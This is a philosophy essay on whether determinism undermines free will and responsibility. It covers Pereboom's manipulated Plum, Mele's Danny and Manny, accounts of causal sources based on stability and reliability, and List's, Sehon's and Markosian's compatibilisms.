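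Dupré's evidence is that strict regularity is rare and hard to produce. A car engine works, roughly, because exploding petrol pushes pistons that turn a shaft. But someone who stood toilet plungers in cans of petrol, tied them to a broomstick and dropped in lighted matches would not have built an engine. Most of an engine's parts are there to stop it doing the other things that exploding petrol can do. Dupré infers that well-made machines are a poor model for the universe. He criticises Mackie on similar grounds. We can keep adding conditions to "lighted matches cause fires" until no exceptions remain, but by then hardly any evidence bears on the generalisation, and if we found an exception we would add another condition.

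In such a world, people are unusually orderly. They build straight roads, keep appointments and carry out plans. Dupré calls them "dense concentrations of causal power" and adds that, unlike cars, they have no controls for anyone else to operate.

The evidence for this attractive picture is weaker than he suggests. He argues, for example, that nobody has found a general solution to Newton's equations for three or more bodies. But that is a limit of our mathematics, and the equations might still determine how the bodies move, as they do for the ball on the billiard table with the obstacle. Lack of evidence for complete laws is also not evidence against them.

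Dupré also acknowledges that if our decisions come from desires, and our desires from our biology and upbringing, each of us may be a place where causal order gathers rather than a source of it. He suggests, following Kant, that we are sources when we act on principles, such as relieving hunger or following the architect's plans. But Fred must have got his principles from somewhere too, and Galen Strawson would ask whether Fred is responsible for having them.

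Agent-causal libertarians try to stop this series of questions at the person. They hold that when Fred acts freely, he himself causes his action, and that this does not just mean that events inside him cause it. They also hold that nothing earlier settles whether he will cause it. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) start from a theory of consciousness and reach the related view that we, and not our neurons, cause what we will.

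A regularity theorist cannot accept that Fred himself, and not an event involving him, causes him to have toast, because the theory relates types of event and Fred is not an event. Fred is around all day but has toast only once, so there is no regularity between him and his having toast. If we add that he has toast after being hungry and deciding to eat, we are talking about events again. Agent-causalists regard this as a reason to reject the regularity theory. But they still face the problem of luck, since nothing about Fred beforehand explains why he causes himself to have toast rather than go without.

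### Plum and the neuroscientists

The best-known argument that determinism prevents us from being the sources of our actions does not mention the ability to do otherwise. Derk Pereboom describes a man called Plum, who kills someone for selfish reasons. Plum is not acting under threat or against his own wishes, he can respond to reasons, and he meets the other conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility. Pereboom tells the story in four ways:

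1. Neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain directly, so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill.
2. Neuroscientists designed Plum at the start of his life so that he would one day reason in this way.
3. Plum's family and community trained him so strictly as a child that he reasons in this way.
4. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world, and the past and the laws entail that he reasons in this way.

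Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between each case and the next could make him responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. If so, nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything. Pereboom, quoted in Torek's *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, says the best explanation of our verdict on the early cases is that deterministic causes beyond Plum's control produced his action. Such causes also produce his action in the fourth case.

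Compatibilists can take what Michael McKenna calls a *hard line* and say that the manipulated man is responsible, or take a *soft line* and find a difference between manipulation and ordinary determinism. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom discusses Fischer's reply, which combines the two. Fischer excuses Plum in the first case because the process that produces his decision is not his own. He holds Plum responsible in the second case, where the neuroscientists intervened only at the beginning.

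A regularity theorist cannot distinguish manipulation from ordinary determinism by saying that the neuroscientists *make* Plum kill, whereas the past and the laws only entail that he will. On his theory, manipulation is also only a pattern in which one sort of event follows another. So if manipulation takes away responsibility and ordinary determinism does not, the two patterns must differ in some way that matters.

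### The most dependable cause

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed such a difference in 2017. Tierney and Glick set out their reply in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, starting from a story by Alfred Mele. Danny lives in a deterministic world. At thirty he finds a wallet containing $500 and the owner's identity card, thinks about returning it, and keeps the money. Manny's life is exactly the same except for how it began. Danny's parents conceived him in the usual way, but a goddess called Diana assembled the fertilised egg that became Manny, because she wanted him to steal that money thirty years later and had worked out how to ensure it.

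Both men's decisions cause their thefts, since an intervention that changed either decision would leave the money unstolen. Deery and Nahmias argue that only Danny's decision is the *source* of the theft. The source of an event, on their account, is the cause with the strongest link to it. Tierney and Glick give names to the two measures of strength:

- *Reliability* is how wide a range of interventions on the cause the link holds for, when the circumstances stay the same.
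- *Stability* is how wide a range of changes in the circumstances the link survives.

Stability is a matter of degree, as *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* explains, whereas the basic interventionist test for whether X causes Y is not. The plans of intelligent agents are usually very stable. William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. The filings just press against a card put in their way, but Romeo finds a way round a wall.

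If Danny's sister had rung with exciting news just as he reached the wallet, he would have been distracted and walked past. Diana would have foreseen such a call to Manny and arranged for him to switch off his phone that morning. Her decision is therefore linked to his theft more stably than his own decision is, which makes her the source. Nothing in Danny's past is linked so stably to what he does. His parents' night together led to his theft only because thirty years of other events happened to go as they did.

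A Humean can accept all of this, because it concerns only which patterns would still hold under which changes. The complete state of the world before Danny's birth is not a source in this sense, because no background circumstances could vary while that state stayed the same.

One can attack the reply by removing the goddess from the story. Suppose a machine that appeared by chance, or a stray force field, had assembled the same fertilised egg. Since the machine has no plan, it would not have adjusted anything for the sister's call, so its link to the theft is not stable. Deery and Nahmias then take the hard line and allow that Manny can be responsible. Yet he has no more say over how his life began than when Diana planned it. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* treats stories of this kind as the standard difficulty for replies that depend on the manipulator, and adds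 some new ones.

Tierney and Glick's main objection is that reliability and stability can favour different causes. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the boss's enemy on a Thursday evening. The assassin's decision has the more reliable link to the murder, because she could have chosen among many methods and times, while the boss chose little more than whether to hire her. The boss's decision has the more stable link. If she had caught a cold, his orders would still have given her a reason to go ahead, and if she had failed, he could have hired someone else. Deery and Nahmias do not explain how to weigh the two measures, and each way of doing so has a drawback:

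| A source must have | Result for the murder | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest link on both measures | Neither is a source | Surely at least one is responsible |
| The strongest link on either measure | Both are sources | Manny is a source too, since his decision is as reliable as Diana's |
| The most reliable link | Only the assassin is a source | The boss is not responsible |
| The most stable link | Only the boss is a source | The assassin is not responsible |
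| A link of some strength | Both are sources to some degree | Manny is as much a source as Danny |

Relying on stability alone also gives odd results in other cases. A distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole might have caused a crash in a wider range of conditions than his distraction would have, but nobody thinks this excuses him. Tierney and Glick conclude that the best target for intervention need not be a responsible person. Although we blame the driver, filling the hole might prevent more crashes.

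Deery and Nahmias could answer that we should compare only people's decisions, and that a boss's orders become part of the assassin's reasons. Tierney and Glick reply that a truck driver who did nothing wrong may also have a more stable link to the crash than the distracted driver does. As for the orders, if we have to consult our views about responsibility before drawing the causal diagram, we cannot use the diagram to work out who is responsible.

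Matheson (2018), in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*, raises a more general worry about the soft line. Even if manipulation differs from determinism, Manny may still be a counterexample to the leading compatibilist accounts of responsibility. He meets their conditions, so if he is not responsible, those conditions are not enough. Deery and Nahmias can add the condition that the agent must be the source of the action. But then whether Manny is to blame depends on what someone intended before he was born, even though he would have thought and acted in exactly the same way without that person.

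Torek looks for the difference in physics instead. Diana's control does not depend on how Manny deliberates, because if one motive had failed she could have used another. The exact past of an ordinary deterministic world is not independent of Danny in this way, because it would have been slightly different if he had returned the wallet. Torek compares this link with the past to one with the future. Alice leaves for work at eight, and two weeks later a snowflake blows off an Antarctic ice shelf. If she had left a second later, the snowflake would have stayed put. Alice has no control over the snowflake, but nobody would conclude that she has no control over when she leaves.

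This works only for someone who already accepts, with Loewer, that microscopic details of the past may depend on what we do. An incompatibilist will say that the snowflake is harmless because it lies in the future. Another reply, from Deery and Nahmias in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, is that determinism does not make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours, so nobody there could do what Diana does. But it is hard to see why Manny's responsibility should depend on whether a being like Diana is physically possible.

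### Choices at the level of the person

Christian List thinks arguments of this sort go wrong when they move between physics and psychology. He believes we should accept as real whatever our best theories in a field require. Physics requires quarks, and the human sciences can explain people's actions only by supposing that people choose among several options. List concludes that these options are as real as quarks.

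He accepts that two people cannot differ in their thoughts without differing physically. But the same thoughts can lead someone to choose tea or coffee, depending on the underlying brain state. He therefore rejects what he calls the *linking thesis*, which says that if only one future is physically possible, only one course of action is possible for an agent.

List gives a similar account of causal control. If Fred had decided to skip breakfast, he would not have had toast. If one of his neurons had fired a little differently, he would probably still have decided on toast and eaten it. His decision, rather than the exact state of his brain, therefore makes the difference to what he eats. An interventionist can use this to explain why it is better to cite the decision as the cause of Fred's breakfast than the precise arrangement of neurons underlying it.

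Like Sekatskaya and Gebharter, Cyr and Gilley object that a person's brain is in only one physical state at a time. They imagine a video game player who thinks that either of two scenes could come next. Different states of the code can produce the scene now on her screen, and some of these lead to one of the next scenes and some to the other. But the code is in only one state, and that state leads to only one next scene. A player who found this out would conclude that the other scene had never been open to her and that she just hadn't known which was coming.

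List objects that the consequence argument mixes levels, because it concerns whether people have a choice about facts of physics. Cyr and Gilley answer that such questions make sense. Someone can have a choice about whether there is beer in the fridge, and someone who presses the right button may have a choice about whether there is an electron in a particle collider.

They conclude that List can keep Fred's alternatives only by not holding the whole physical past and the laws fixed, and that he has not argued for this step. Sekatskaya and Gebharter openly take this step when they propose holding only the agential past fixed. The objection does not affect List's account of causal control, since Fred's decision can make the difference to his breakfast even if he could not have decided otherwise.

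Scott Sehon tries to avoid the problem by denying that we explain actions by their causes. He thinks we explain Jane's walk by its goal, meeting her friend, and that an action is free to the extent that we can explain it this way. He thinks determinism does not matter because it is about causes. Cyr and Gilley test this account with another of Mele's stories. Whenever Norm is about to carry out an intention, Martians use rays to move his body exactly as he intended, and they let go if he changes his mind. Norm's movements have a goal, so on Sehon's account they are free actions, although the Martians, rather than Norm, seem to be moving his body.

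Norm's case is awkward for interventionists too. His intention passes their test for being a cause, because changing it would change how his body moves. But the movement depends on his choice by way of the Martians, so to call the movement his own, an interventionist would also have to say something about how the choice leads to the movement.

### Agents as causes in a deterministic world

Most philosophers who think agents themselves are causes are libertarians, but Ned Markosian is a compatibilist. He holds that an action is morally free if and only if the person who performs it causes it. In his example, Yasmin asks Imran for the salt, Imran passes it, and Yasmin thanks him. Her request may begin a deterministic chain of events that leads to his passing the salt, but Imran himself can also be a cause of that action.

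Markosian uses this to reject rule beta in the consequence argument. What happened a million years ago is not up to Imran, and neither is whether those events determined what he does now. But Markosian finds it plausible that Imran's action is partly up to him if he is one of its causes. Cyr and Gilley reply that the consequence argument is about whether Imran could have done otherwise. If the past and the laws are fixed and entail that he passes the salt, he will pass it, whether the cause is events or Imran himself.

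Markosian denies that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. He thinks people will find this easier to believe once they realise that Imran himself causes his action. Cyr and Gilley answer that he gives no support for this, and see no reason why anyone who doubted Imran's responsibility should change their mind. Manipulation makes the difficulty worse, because Diana could presumably have designed Manny to be a person who causes his own theft. Markosian would then have to hold Manny responsible or explain what else Manny lacks.

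Cyr and Gilley call the views of List, Sehon and Markosian "easy" compatibilisms, because each promises to remove the threat of determinism by pointing to something philosophers had overlooked. They think all three succeed only by considering facts close to the agent, such as his psychology, goals or causal power, and leaving out the distant past and the laws of nature. Anyone who says that an agent in a deterministic world could have done otherwise must deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws are. Lewis and Loewer admit this and try to make the denial acceptable. Cyr and Gilley would count it as progress if facts about agency gave us a new reason for such a denial, but they doubt that anyone will find one.

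Humean compatibilists already have a reason to reject the fixity of the laws, but it comes from their view of what laws are rather than from anything about agents. That reason does not help them with Manny, because even if the laws are partly up to him, they are partly up to Danny in the same way. A Humean who wants to excuse one and blame the other must still base the distinction on how their actions come about.
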